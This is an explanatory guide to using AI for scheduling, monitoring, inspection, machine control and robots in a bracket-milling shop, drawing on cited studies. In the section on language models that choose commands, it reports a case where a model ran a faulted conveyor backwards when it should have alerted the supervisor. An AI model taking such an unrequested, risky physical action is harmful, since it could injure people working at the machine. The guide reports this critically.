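A program can rebuild a schedule every few minutes, but people have already acted on the old one. The machinist may have mounted the clamps for the brackets, and a colleague may have brought the blanks. If replacing the setup takes 40 minutes, a new plan that would otherwise save 30 minutes makes the shop slower. People who see the sequence change several times a day also stop preparing jobs in advance.

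Planners call this instability nervousness. *Bayesian dynamic scheduling of multipurpose batch processes under incomplete look-ahead information* (2025) simulated batch plants that rebuilt their whole schedule at fixed intervals. Lower costs generally came with more schedule changes, but more frequent replanning did not always reduce costs. In one scenario, the researchers tried intervals from 1 to 12 hours, and the 12-hour interval was best for both cost and stability. They found it hard to predict the best interval, so a plant should compare several in a simulation of its own work.

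Two settings limit the disruption from replanning. The shop can freeze the schedule for the next few hours, so that only a breakdown or missing material can change it. The software can also add a penalty to the objective for every job it moves. If each moved job counts as one hour of lateness, a new plan that moves six jobs to save two hours of lateness scores worse than the old one.

### Testing a plan in a digital twin

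A digital twin is a simulation of a machine or plant that is kept updated with data from the real one. The planner can use it to simulate a new schedule a hundred times from the current state of every job and machine, with varying durations and breakdowns. If job 1 finishes by hour 33 in 90 of the runs, hour 33 is a reasonable time to promise.

*From Production Envelopes to Executable Schedules* (2025) shows why such tests are useful. It scaled demand and changeover times to 80%, 100% and 120% of their normal values, which gave nine scenarios. When demand rose to 120%, the paper's own method still delivered every order on time. Scheduling the earliest due date first delivered about 97% on time, and scheduling the shortest job first delivered only 82%. Because only demand and changeover times varied, the results don't show how the methods would cope with a broken machine.

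A twin can repeat the errors in the plan. If both use the routing's milling time of 6 hours and the job really takes longer, the simulation will confirm a schedule that fails in the shop. The planner can test the twin by giving it last month's starting position, releases and breakdowns and comparing its finish times with the real ones. If its finish times are regularly a day too early, the twin isn't ready for testing new plans.

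### When planners override the software

Overrides usually improve the plan when they are based on facts the software lacks, such as a customer saying by phone that the brackets can wait a week.

Sometimes workers override an instruction mainly to avoid inconvenience. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied Alibaba's packing workers, who departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some had a better solution than the software, while others found the instruction too complicated to follow, for example because the items barely fitted into the box. The researchers then changed the software to predict when workers would switch to a larger box and to suggest a different solution from the start. In a randomised experiment, among packages for which the software predicted a switch, the share that workers switched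 fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing time fell by 4.5%. Packing a box is simpler than planning a factory, but a shop can also use frequent overrides to find instructions that don't work in practice.

Overrides do harm when the planner sees the benefit and someone else bears the consequences. Suppose an urgent one-hour job interrupts milling of the brackets, and removing and remounting their clamps takes 40 minutes. Five such interruptions a week take up 3 hours and 20 minutes of machine time in clamp changes alone and delay orders for customers who didn't call.

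To tell helpful overrides from harmful ones, the shop has to log the time, the software's plan, the planner's change and the reason, which the planner can pick from a short list. The software should save its original plan automatically, because nobody can reconstruct it later. At the end of the month, the digital twin can replay both plans with the actual durations and breakdowns and compare the late orders. If the original plan was impossible to carry out, the override was right.

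The results are most useful when grouped by the reason for the change. If a change marked "urgent customer" regularly makes three other orders late, the shop can limit such changes to one a week. It should avoid ranking planners by their results, because those who handle the hardest weeks make the most changes. A ranking would also encourage planners to stop recording changes, and an AI system that produced it could fall under the AI Act's employment entry.

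## Monitoring machines and inspecting parts

The brackets now spend 9 hours on the milling machine. During that time the cutter wears down, and some brackets may come out scratched or with a burr. Sensors can monitor the cutter's condition, and a camera can inspect the brackets. In both cases, software turns the measurements into a number, and someone has to decide how high that number may go before a person steps in.

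### From the sensor to the action

A vibration sensor produces too many readings to judge one by one. In *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) take 50,000 readings from the steady part of each cut and condense the vibration in three directions into 84 features. One of these, the root mean square, measures the overall strength of the vibration. Another, kurtosis, rises when the signal contains rare, large spikes, which can mean that the cutting edge has chipped.

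A model then turns the features into a score, such as the probability that the cutter is worn. When the score passes a threshold, the software raises an alarm. The alarm should lead to an action agreed in advance, for example measuring the cutter before the next bracket. Otherwise the machinist has to work out what to do in the middle of a job.

Other signals go through the same steps, and each has its own sources of confusion:

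| Signal | Fault it can reveal | Harmless change that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration | Chipped cutter, damaged bearing | Different clamps, a harder batch of metal |
| Motor current | Blunt cutter, which needs more force | A deeper cut in a new program |
| Temperature | Friction in a bearing, blocked coolant | A hot afternoon |
| Image | Scratch, burr, missing hole | An ageing lamp, a drop of oil |

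The software can rule out some harmless causes if it receives the NC program, material and tool number from the MES. It can then compare each cut with earlier cuts of the same kind, so that it doesn't report a deeper cut as a blunt tool.

### Learning from good examples only

Faults are rare, so examples of them are scarce. If 1% of brackets are defective and there are ten kinds of defect, the shop has to photograph 10,000 brackets to get an average of ten pictures of each kind. Good maintenance makes the shortage worse for machines, because a shop that always replaces its cutters in time has no recordings of a failing cutter.

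Anomaly detection avoids the problem by learning from normal examples and flagging whatever differs from them. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing neural network to turn each small square of a picture into a list of numbers. It stores the lists from good parts, leaving out near-duplicates. For a new part, it measures how far each square's list is from the most similar stored list. A square with a scratch should have a list far from all the stored ones.

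The program also uses good parts to set the threshold. It sets aside an eighth of the training pictures and calculates the same distances for them. If 95% of these distances are below 2.0, it multiplies 2.0 by a fixed factor of about 1.3 to 1.5 and marks any part with a distance above the result as an anomaly. This requires no defective parts, but without testing any, nobody knows yet how many defects the system will miss.

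An anomaly detector may flag a harmless fingerprint, and it may accept a scratch if the "good" training pictures included scratched parts by mistake. Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, looked for such pictures in a set of reflective metal parts from Los Alamos National Laboratory. They ran 19 detectors on the pictures used to train them and listed every picture that at least six detectors flagged. Removing the listed pictures raised one detector's score on one group of parts from 0.50 to 0.76, but lowered another detector's score on a different group from 0.69 to 0.36. Some of the removed pictures may have shown unusual but good parts, so an expert should look at each listed picture before deleting it.

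The definition of a defect can also change. *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics* (2026) tests detectors on specification changes that make a normal feature a defect, or the reverse. If a customer stops accepting light tool marks on the brackets, the shop has to remove every picture with these marks from the training set, or the detector will keep classifying them as normal.

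### False rejects and escapes

Suppose the customer orders 10,000 more brackets and 1% of them turn out defective. The camera system catches 95% of the defective brackets and wrongly flags 3% of the good ones:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 392 | 9,608 | 10,000 |

The 5 defective brackets that the system accepts are escapes, and the 297 good ones that it flags are false rejects. Only 95 of the 392 flagged brackets, or 24%, are defective. This share is low, even though both error rates look small, because good brackets outnumber defective ones 99 to 1. If the shop improved its milling until only 0.1% of brackets were defective, just 3% of the brackets flagged by the same system would be defective.

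Scrapping everything the system flags would waste €2,970 worth of good brackets. Having a person recheck the 392 flagged brackets would cost €196, at 30 seconds per bracket and €60 an hour. Checking all 10,000 by hand at the same rate would cost €5,000.

The shop can move the threshold to reduce escapes, but this increases false rejects. The next table assumes that the scores of good and defective brackets follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the second look is always right. The cost covers second looks and escapes.

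| Good parts flagged | Escapes | False rejects | Defective share of flagged parts | Cost at €10 per escape | Cost at €50 per escape | Cost at €200 per escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 990 | 9% | €555 | €595 | €745 |
| 3% | 5 | 297 | 24% | €246 | €446 | €1,196 |
| 1% | 12 | 99 | 47% | €214 | €694 | €2,494 |
| 0.3% | 22 | 30 | 72% | €274 | €1,154 | €4,454 |

If missing a cosmetic scratch costs the shop €10 in goodwill, the cheapest setting flags 1% of the good brackets. If a missed defect costs €200, the shop should flag 10% of them, even though more than nine in ten alarms will then be false. Buyers need to know both the share of defects a system misses and the share of good parts it flags, measured at the same threshold. A vendor who advertises "95% detection" gives only the first, and a system that flags every part detects 100%.

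### Harder parts, other lighting, new products

For years, the usual test for image inspection was MVTec AD, a collection of pictures of 15 kinds of products and surfaces. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, retrained a leading detector on it and measured an AUROC of 99.7. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen defective part gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50.

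The image-processing company MVTec has since released MVTec AD 2, which has eight harder inspection tasks and more than 8,000 pictures. Some test pictures use lighting absent from the training pictures. On this set, INP-Former scored 63.4, even after retraining on the new products.

Lighting explains only a small part of the drop, since the detector scored just 68.2 on the pictures taken in regular light. The larger cause must be the parts and defects. Underexposure lowered the score by another 4 points, and overexposure didn't lower it. These comparisons are rough, because each product had only 4 to 12 good pictures per lighting condition.

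SuperADD does better on the same pictures. Roming and colleagues measured how well the areas it marks match the real defects, using the F1 score, which reaches 100% only if the program marks every defective pixel and no others:

| Product | Same lighting as in training | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 88.5% | 86.1% |
| Rice | 73.8% | 74.3% |
| Walnuts | 70.9% | 68.8% |
| Fruit jelly | 68.0% | 67.8% |
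| Glass vials | 64.4% | 63.5% |
| Sheet metal | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Wall plugs | 26.4% | 18.4% |
| Cans | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Average | 57.4% | 54.4% |

These figures measure how accurately a program marks each defect, not the share of defective parts it catches. A program that marks half of a scratch scores poorly, even though the shop would still reject the part. The low values for cans do show a weakness, because very thin scratches on shiny metal often went undetected.

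Mixed lighting lowered SuperADD's score by only 3 points on average, perhaps because its developers had randomly brightened and darkened the training pictures. Some older methods are much more sensitive to lighting changes. EfficientAD's average fell from 15.4% to 8.0%, and *SuperAD* (2025) reports that a method called MSFlow lost 51.1% of its score on a related measure.

SuperADD also had trouble with missing pieces, such as an empty vial. A bracket missing a hole might cause the same trouble, so it makes sense to add a simple program that counts the holes.

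Small defects are also easy to miss. Liang and Osorio Rivera set a threshold for the older MVTec AD pictures and found that INP-Former flagged only 63.6% of the 250 pictures with the smallest defects. Low resolution is one likely reason. On MVTec AD 2, their software shrank each picture to 392 pixels across. If an 80 mm bracket fills the picture, each pixel covers about 0.2 mm, and a scratch 0.05 mm wide almost disappears. SuperADD cuts the picture into overlapping sections, which preserves more detail but takes more computing. A buyer should ask for the catch rate by defect size, since an average can hide poor results on small defects.

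New products are a bigger problem than new lighting. When Liang and Osorio Rivera applied a version of INP-Former trained on one collection to two others without changing it, it scored 69.2 and 51.5. After they adjusted about 5% of the model using pictures of good parts from the new collections, the scores rose to 98.2 and 94.4. But the adjustment used an average of 242 pictures per product in the smaller collection, more than the 200 brackets in the original order. This kind of image inspection therefore suits a catalogue product much better than a part the shop makes once.

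The tests by Szklarzewski and colleagues also show that a detector's ranking on public data is a poor guide to how it will perform in a particular factory. They divided the metal parts into three groups by the colours in the pictures. One detector, CFlow, ranked second of 19 in the first group and last in the second. Some of this difference is due to chance, because each test contained only 10 to 21 defective parts. A shop should try several detectors on its own parts and keep every defective part it finds for these trials.

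### Tool wear and remaining life

A wear model classifies the cutter, for example as fresh, worn or due for replacement. Chen and colleagues' model sorted cuts into three such states with an F1 score of 98.4%, using 10 of 84 features. However, the test cuts came from the same tools as the training cuts. Consecutive cuts with one tool are almost alike, so a model can do well on them without learning much about wear in general. Chen and colleagues also tried their system on 146 milling records from NASA with other materials, sensors and cutting conditions, but they call the result only preliminary evidence that it works elsewhere. Before buying, the shop should insist on a test with tools that don't appear in the training data at all.

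A second kind of model predicts the remaining useful life, the time until the tool or machine reaches its limit. Suppose the shop replaces a cutter when the worn strip on its edge is 0.3 mm wide. If the strip measures 0.1 mm after 3 hours and 0.2 mm after 6, projecting the wear in a straight line gives another 3 hours, exactly enough for the 9 hours of milling. But wear often speeds up towards the end, and cutters differ, so, as with delivery dates, it is safer to plan with a time that nine in ten cutters survive than with the average.

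Learned models predict failure using patterns from machines that ran until they failed, rather than a straight-line projection. Such histories are rare, and a cutter that the shop replaced early looks the same in the records as one that wore out. If the shop changes every cutter after 6 hours, a model trained without accounting for early replacement learns that cutters last 6 hours, even if most would last 8. The shop therefore needs to record why each cutter was removed.

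*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) reports good results on a common benchmark of simulated aircraft engines. The model missed 1 of the 25 engines that needed maintenance and raised false alarms for 3 of the 75 that didn't, an error rate of 4% in each group. If only 1% of a factory's machines needed maintenance, rather than a quarter as in this test, the same error rates would produce about four false alarms for every correct one, because machines that didn't need maintenance would far outnumber those that did.

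### When a check pays

False alarms matter less when a breakdown is expensive. Suppose that checking the spindle of the milling machine costs €400 and a breakdown costs €8,000. By the same rule as for checking the readings from a drawing, a check that reliably prevents the breakdown pays when

probability of breakdown × €8,000 > €400

so the probability has to exceed 400 ÷ 8,000 = 5%. The shop can accept 19 false alarms for every real one and still break even.

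The 5% limit assumes that the check always prevents the breakdown. If it stops only half of the breakdowns, because some bearings are already too damaged to save when the alarm comes, the limit doubles to 10%. A model that predicts failures accurately but too late is of little use beyond giving the shop time to order a spare part.

Each alarm must also meet the 5% threshold, not just the average. Suppose 10 alarms each have a 40% chance of being real and 90 others each have a 2% chance. The average is 5.8%, so the 100 checks together pay for themselves, but the shop would save far more by skipping the 90 weak alarms. Deciding which alarms to skip requires accurate probabilities. To test them, the shop can take all cases where the model gave a probability of about 5% and nobody intervened, and check whether roughly one in twenty of the machines broke down.

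The right alarm threshold depends on the machine. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) assumes that a false alarm costs $500 and a missed failure $25,000, which puts the threshold at a failure probability of about 2%. *From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025) tried a range of thresholds on data from ship systems and a milling machine, and found that the number of false alarms was quite sensitive to the choice. Anyone installing such a system should allow a few weeks to adjust the threshold, during which the system records alarms but does not yet send them to the machinists.

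A learned model should also beat simple rules, such as an alarm whenever the temperature passes 70 °C. *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning* (2025) includes a fixed threshold among its baselines, and a buyer can ask a vendor for the same comparison.

### Evidence from factories

Predictive maintenance is based on a machine's measured condition, preventive maintenance follows a fixed schedule, and reactive maintenance happens after a breakdown. In a survey by NIST, the US standards institute, maintenance at the plants was on average 45.7% reactive, 31.8% preventive and 17.3% predictive.

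Field studies with a comparison group are scarce. In *Maintenance Costs and Advanced Maintenance Techniques in Manufacturing Machinery*, Thomas and Weiss compared 71 US manufacturers using their answers to the NIST survey. The half that relied less on reactive maintenance had 52.7% less unplanned downtime and 78.5% fewer defects than the other half. Within that half, the plants that relied more on predictive maintenance had 18.5% less downtime and 87.3% fewer defects than those that relied more on preventive maintenance.

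But the plants with more predictive maintenance also spent about three times as much on maintenance relative to their sales, and they lost more sales to delays and defects. Thomas and Weiss suggest that these plants may have adopted the technique because their customers are more demanding. They call the results anecdotal because each of the two smaller groups had fewer than 20 plants. The plants also chose their own methods, so a well-run plant may have both better maintenance and fewer defects without one causing the other. The evidence is stronger for servicing machines before they break down, and plants can do much of this on a fixed schedule without any AI.

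Company reports provide even weaker evidence. The trade magazine Food Engineering reports that the packaging maker Amcor found a potential 2% reduction in unscheduled downtime early in its programme, but mentions no comparison group.

A shop can compare machines with and without the system, but breakdowns are too rare for a quick answer. If ten machines without it have 10 breakdowns in a year and ten similar machines with it have 7, the difference could easily be chance. Recording what the technician finds after each alarm is faster. If technicians find a damaged part after 6 of 30 alarms, the hit rate is 20%, well above the 5% limit in the example.

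### Language models that explain alarms

A language model can turn an alarm such as "anomaly score 0.83" into a sentence about the likely cause and the next step. The machinist can't work out what to do from the score alone. In the system of Chen and colleagues, ordinary software first determines the wear state, the confidence, the most important features and the recommended action. The language model only puts these results into words and never receives the raw vibration data.

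Experienced engineers rated these reports without knowing how they were produced, and preferred them to text from fixed templates. But an improved template with better-organised information closed most of the gap, so a shop can start with a good template and avoid the risk of made-up content.

Letting the language model make the diagnosis is riskier. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) gave seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, data from 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant with six possible conditions. The models diagnosed each run twice, first unaided and then with the answer of a simple statistical model trained on such data.

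| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.7% |
| Language models with the specialist's answer | 77.4% |
| Specialist alone | 83.3% |
| Always choosing the right one of the two, if either was right | 92.8% |

The specialist's answer helped the language models, but the combination was still worse than the specialist alone. The language models failed to correct themselves in 140 of the 295 cases where they were wrong at first and the specialist was right. They made the opposite error less often, adopting the specialist's wrong answer in 15 of the 99 cases where only the language model was right at first.

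Kim chose the specialist because it made enough mistakes to study, and the test did not include the GPT-6 models. More reasoning effort did not clearly solve the problem. For now, the screen should show the specialist's diagnosis unchanged, with the language model's explanation next to it. If the two disagree, a technician should look at the machine.

Language models do better when they can gather more information. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) reports that language models struggled to diagnose a simulated appliance from its sensor data alone, and that the best ones succeeded by ruling out faults step by step. Agents that search several factory systems this way are part of the connections between the phases.

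### Drift after a change

A monitoring system learns what is normal from its training data, but what is normal changes over time. A cutter from another manufacturer vibrates differently as soon as it starts cutting. Aluminium from a new supplier may have a visible grain that the camera system misclassifies as scratches.

Such drift usually shows first in the share of flagged parts. In the example, the system flags 3.9% of all brackets, or about 8 in a batch of 200. By chance alone, the number rarely exceeds 16, so a batch with 25 flagged brackets should be investigated. So should a batch with none, which would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 batches. An unusually low count is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. For example, a film of oil on the lens blurs the picture, so scratches no longer show and fewer parts are rejected.

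To find the cause, the shop can keep a box of 20 good and 20 defective brackets and photograph them at the start of each shift and after every change of tool, supplier or lamp. If the scores of these brackets have changed, the camera or the light has changed. If only the scores of new brackets have changed, the new brackets are different, and a person has to decide whether the difference is a defect. If it isn't, the shop adds pictures of the new brackets to the training set and inspects by hand until the system works again.

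The shop can test for sensitivity to drift before it buys. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) adds artificial changes to test pictures, and *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) uses 120 pictures of each specimen from different angles and in different light. In an hour, someone at the shop can run a small version by photographing the 40 brackets from the box, dimming the lamp, moving the camera by a centimetre, photographing them again and counting how many verdicts have changed.

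### Alarm fatigue

Even a very low false-alarm rate adds up. Suppose software checks four signals on each of ten machines once a minute, and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. In an eight-hour shift, that makes

10 × 4 × 480 × 0.001 ≈ 19 false alarms

If a real fault occurs once a month, the machinists will learn to ignore alarms long before it happens. Raising the cost of a breakdown in the formula doesn't cure this alarm fatigue. The 5% limit takes into account the €400 cost of each check but not the machinists' loss of attention.

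The alarm log shows the problem early. People take longer to respond, more of them silence the alarm within a few seconds, and fewer record what they found. The shop can test the response directly by triggering a practice alarm once a month and measuring how long someone takes to reach the machine.

Requiring the signal to stay above the threshold for three minutes removes many false alarms but delays real alarms slightly. This delay is acceptable for a slowly wearing bearing but not for a broken cutter, which can ruin a bracket in seconds. The shop can also send less urgent alarms to the maintenance planner as a daily list and use the siren only for those that need immediate action.

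### Inspectors who stop looking

The person who rechecks the flagged brackets has a similar problem, because three out of four are good, and after a long run of good ones it is tempting to approve the next without looking closely. Nobody checks the brackets that the system has accepted. The software of Szklarzewski and colleagues highlights the suspicious area and leaves the final decision to the inspector. Inspectors had only begun to try it, and the researchers had not yet measured its effect on the inspectors' speed or consistency.

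When an inspector has stopped looking, the time recorded for each part gets shorter and almost all of the recorded decisions are the same. This is only a hint, since experienced inspectors are also fast. Rechecking accepted parts does not help much either. With 5 defective brackets among 9,608 accepted, a random sample of 200 contains 0.1 defective brackets on average, so it will usually contain none whether or not the inspection works.

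The shop can get a clearer answer by seeding defects. It takes brackets with known defects, marks them so that only a supervisor can recognise them, and mixes them into normal production. It can test the system by passing these brackets under the camera, and the inspector by placing them among the flagged brackets. They should include small and unusual defects, because detecting a deep scratch across the whole surface proves little.

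If an inspector finds all of 20 seeded brackets, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. It takes 59 finds without a miss to be 95% sure that the rate is below 5%, or about three months at five seeded brackets a week. The inspectors should know that the test exists, and any works council should agree to it beforehand, since the results also measure individual performance. The supervisor has to count the seeded brackets back in before each delivery, or defective parts will go to the customer.

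## Letting AI control machines and robots

When a monitoring system reports a worn cutter, a machinist still decides what to do about it. A shop can also let software act on the machine directly, which is faster. The table starts with software that only advises and ends with software that moves a robot:

| Authority | Example in the bracket shop | Possible result of an error | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
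| Suggest a setting | The screen proposes a slower feed | The machinist accepts a bad value | The machinist's judgement |
| Change a setting within fixed limits | A controller slows the feed during the cut | A spoiled bracket or a broken cutter | The limits |
| Choose the next command | An agent starts a conveyor | A jam or a collision | A list of permitted commands |
| Move a robot | A robot arm loads blanks into the milling machine | An injury | Separate safety functions |

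When AI only writes the NC program, the shop has time for a simulation and a dry run before cutting, but there is no time for either when AI controls the machine during the cut.

### Controlling the feed rate during a cut

The NC program moves the cutter through the bracket at 1,430 mm per minute. If the cutter gets blunt or the metal is harder than usual, the cutting force rises and can bend or break the cutter. A controller can reduce this risk by measuring the cut, predicting the force and adjusting the feed rate. It also checks the new rate against limits and switches to a safe state if something goes wrong.

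Many older milling machines have no force sensor, but their controls already record signals such as motor current. They record these signals too slowly to track the force on each tooth. At 9,550 revolutions per minute, the spindle turns 159 times a second, so a control that records 100 readings a second gets less than one per turn.

*A Lightweight Hybrid Approach for Milling Force Reconstruction from Internal Machine Signals* (2026) uses a trained model to predict only the average force. A fixed formula then calculates how the force rises and falls during each turn of the cutter. The results closely matched those the same formula gave for measured forces, with R² values of 0.962 and 0.982 in two directions, where 1 is a perfect match. Because both sets of results came from the formula, these values do not reflect any error in the formula itself. The tests covered several cutters and two materials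 but only one machine.

Suppose the target is 200 newtons and the model estimates 250. Force rises roughly in proportion to the feed, so the controller reduces the feed to

1,430 × 200 ÷ 250 = 1,144 mm per minute

The next measurements show the effect of this change, and the controller corrects again if necessary. *Real-Time AI-Driven Milling Digital Twin Towards Extreme Low-Latency* (2025) describes this feedback as critical to the stability of the whole system.

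Before the new value reaches the machine, an ordinary program compares it with limits set by the planner, for example 70% and 120% of the programmed feed (1,001 and 1,716 mm per minute). The limits matter most when the measurement is wrong. If a stuck signal produced an estimate of 100 newtons, the controller would output double the programmed feed, 2,860 mm per minute, and the program would limit it to 1,716.

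Because predictions are never exact, a limit on a predicted value should be stricter than the real one. In *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (2026), the real limit was 800 kelvin, so the researchers gave the learned controller a limit of 787 kelvin. The true temperature then stayed below 800 kelvin on all three test paths, and the average laser power changed by less than 0.5%. Such a margin only covers errors up to the size seen in the tests, so a new material requires new tests.

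If the signal disappears, the controller can return to the programmed feed, which the shop has already tried on the first bracket. But if the controller had just slowed down because of a high force, it should stop the feed, since the programmed value would push a blunt cutter even harder. It should also stop the feed and call the machinist if the force stays too high at the lower feed limit. A log of how often the feed reaches a limit helps to find problems that develop more slowly. If the feed stays at 70% for half the batch, either the planned feed or the force model is wrong.

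A shop that only wants to save time should first try better planning without machine learning. *Lexicographic optimization for real-time CNC feedrate planning with coupled orientation handling* (Xu and Verl, 2026) uses a conventional optimisation method to calculate the feed along the toolpath. On a curved test part, this cut machining time by more than 15% compared with an industrial control. A 15% reduction would save 54 minutes of the 6 hours of pure cutting for the brackets, though a part with mostly straight cuts might gain less. A plan calculated from the toolpath can't react to a cutter that is getting blunt, so the two methods complement each other.

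### Learned control on a tyre line

Reinforcement learning can replace hand-written rules for adjusting machines. *Intelligent Collaborative Optimization for Rubber Tyre Film Production* (2025) tested a learned policy on an operating production line at the company MESNAC. When the researchers raised or lowered the target width of the rubber film, the policy brought the film to the new width without significant overshoot.

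The test ran on a real production line, so it is stronger evidence than a simulation. But a change of target is a fairly easy test, because the engineers choose when it happens and how large it is, whereas a new batch of rubber or a worn roller affects the line without warning. Before letting such a policy run a line, a plant should alternate between the policy and the existing controller for several weeks and compare the variation in width, the scrap and how often operators had to take over.

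### Language models that choose the next command

A language model can control a plant by reading a log of events and choosing the next command. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) evaluates this with 100 test cases for a modular production system in a laboratory. In one case, the log shows that a workpiece has reached a holder on the conveyor, and the correct command is to read its identification tag. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference command.

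Xia tested five models, then fine-tuned them on pairs of events and correct commands and tested them again:

| Model | Routine, before | Exceptional, before | Routine, after | Exceptional, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87% | 50% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen2-7B | 63% | 69% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 3% | 99% | 91% |
| Mistral-7Bx8 | 34% | 19% | 61% | 9% |

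Across all 100 cases, GPT-4o improved from 81% to 100%, and the other four improved from 75% to 95%, 65% to 97%, 37% to 96% and 29% to 45%. The percentages imply that 68 cases were routine and 32 were exceptional, such as missing parts and failed sensors.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o got every routine case right but 19 of the 32 exceptional ones wrong. This limits the model's usefulness to a buyer, because a conventional program can already handle the routine cases. Xia also considers conventional control more efficient and reliable for simple, repetitive tasks, and sees the benefit of language models in situations that nobody can list in advance.

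In one of the errors, a conveyor had failed to move forward, and the model ran it backwards to clear a possible jam when it should have alerted the supervisor. An evaluator gave the model's explanation three points out of five, since trying to clear a jam is not absurd. But the command could have injured anyone reaching into the conveyor at that moment.

The 100% result after fine-tuning is also uncertain, because with no errors in 32 exceptional cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 9%. Xia recommends fine-tuning only when the range of possible inputs is known, which is hard to achieve for exceptions. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones would probably do better without fine-tuning. However, people supervised the laboratory plant throughout, so the results don't show how any model would perform unattended.

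A shop that wants to try letting an AI model control machines should limit the model to a short list of commands and have an ordinary program check each command against the state of the machines. For instance, if the conveyor has reported a fault, the program blocks every command to move it until a person has inspected the conveyor. Before the first live run, the shop can replay last year's stoppages from the log and compare the model's commands with what the staff did.

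### Robots in production

A conventional industrial robot repeats positions that an engineer has taught it, so it misses a part that lies a few millimetres from its usual place. Learned control uses camera images to adjust the movement. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on a live production line for electric motors, where a two-armed robot pushed three flexible cables into holes with 0.3 to 0.6 mm of clearance and soldered them. The robot followed taught movements wherever the work was predictable and used learned control only for gripping and inserting the cables and for aligning the soldering iron.

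In 5 hours and 10 minutes, the robot made 108 motors and completed 322 of 324 cable operations correctly (99.4%). In the other two, the software registered the insertion too early and the cable came loose. An operator found both faults during routine inspection and repaired each in about 47 seconds. If the faults were on different motors, 1.9% of the motors needed repair, which is a more useful figure for a factory than the rate per cable operation.

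The robot was about as fast as experienced workers once breaks and pauses are counted. It took 159 seconds per motor and the workers took 141, but Kim and colleagues assume that workers take a ten-minute break every hour, which brings their average to 169 seconds. The robot also paused when people came close to load parts, and it averaged 172 seconds per motor over the whole run. The gain comes from freeing the operator, who could inspect finished motors while the robot soldered. Kim and colleagues estimate that this would raise the output of the whole motor factory by about 5%.

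Each learned task needed less than 20 minutes of recorded data, but development and integration took over a year. The robot's maker ran the five-hour trial in its own factory, and the trial was too short to show how well the robot works with worn grippers or cables from a new supplier.

General-purpose robot models could avoid much of that engineering. They learn from many robots and tasks, and turn pictures and written instructions directly into movements. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) adapted one such model, Pi0.5, to a packaging job at a Siemens factory in Erlangen. The robot had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and press it into a box so that the lid would close. The team recorded about 10 hours of demonstrations, 2,535 in total, in which a person steered the robot by hand.

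The success rate fell short of the team's expectations. The paper lists each type of error as a share of the failures, and these shares suggest at least 13 failures in each of the last two 30-bag trials. That would be a success rate of 57% at best. In 65% of the failures, some of the contents stayed on top of the product, and in 23% the robot picked up several bags at once. Many failures began with a poor camera view, so a better camera position might help as much as a better model.

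Kim and colleagues tried the same model on the motor line's tasks. With the same amount of data, the model inserted cables less reliably than conventional software. Their own method succeeded in over 99% of the tests.

Newer models are much better at controlling robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks and reports that the best model now succeeds in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. Robots are still slow, and most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Gemini Robotics 2.5 de Google atteint 96 % lors d'un essai* (2026), Google DeepMind's latest model reached a 96% success rate with humanoid robots in a factory trial of 200 tasks.

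Whether a 96% success rate is enough depends on how fast the robot works. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), the maker of another robot, the G2, says the robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, or one every 12.6 seconds. At that pace, a 96% success rate would mean about 11 failures an hour, and someone would have to stay next to the robot. *Habilis-β* (2026) measures the average time between human interventions because interventions are often the largest cost in production. A buyer should ask for this figure over several weeks, and for how long each intervention took.

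### Why safety functions stay separate

A safety function is a part of the control system whose failure could injure someone, such as an emergency stop or a switch that halts the spindle when the door opens. Engineers normally keep these functions out of the machine-learning software.

Engineers can list the ways an ordinary safety circuit fails, such as a broken wire or a stuck contact, and they design the circuit so that a broken wire cuts the power. A neural network, however, can fail even when all its hardware works. If a person crouches in a posture missing from the training pictures, the network may classify the space as empty, and nothing in its output looks unusual.

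Another obstacle is the required reliability. According to IBF Solutions, the earlier robot standards called for performance level d and category 3. Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours on average, and category 3 means that no single fault may disable the protection. Engineers can calculate a circuit's failure rate from the known rates of its components, but they have no such figures for a neural network and would have to rely on testing. Showing a rate below one in a million hours with 95% confidence takes about three million hours without a failure, or 340 years with one robot.

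Finally, the emergency stop has to work even if the model's computer has crashed or is still sending movement commands, so it cuts the power through its own circuit. The shop can test this by pressing the button during one learned movement and unplugging the model's computer during another. The robot should stop safely both times.

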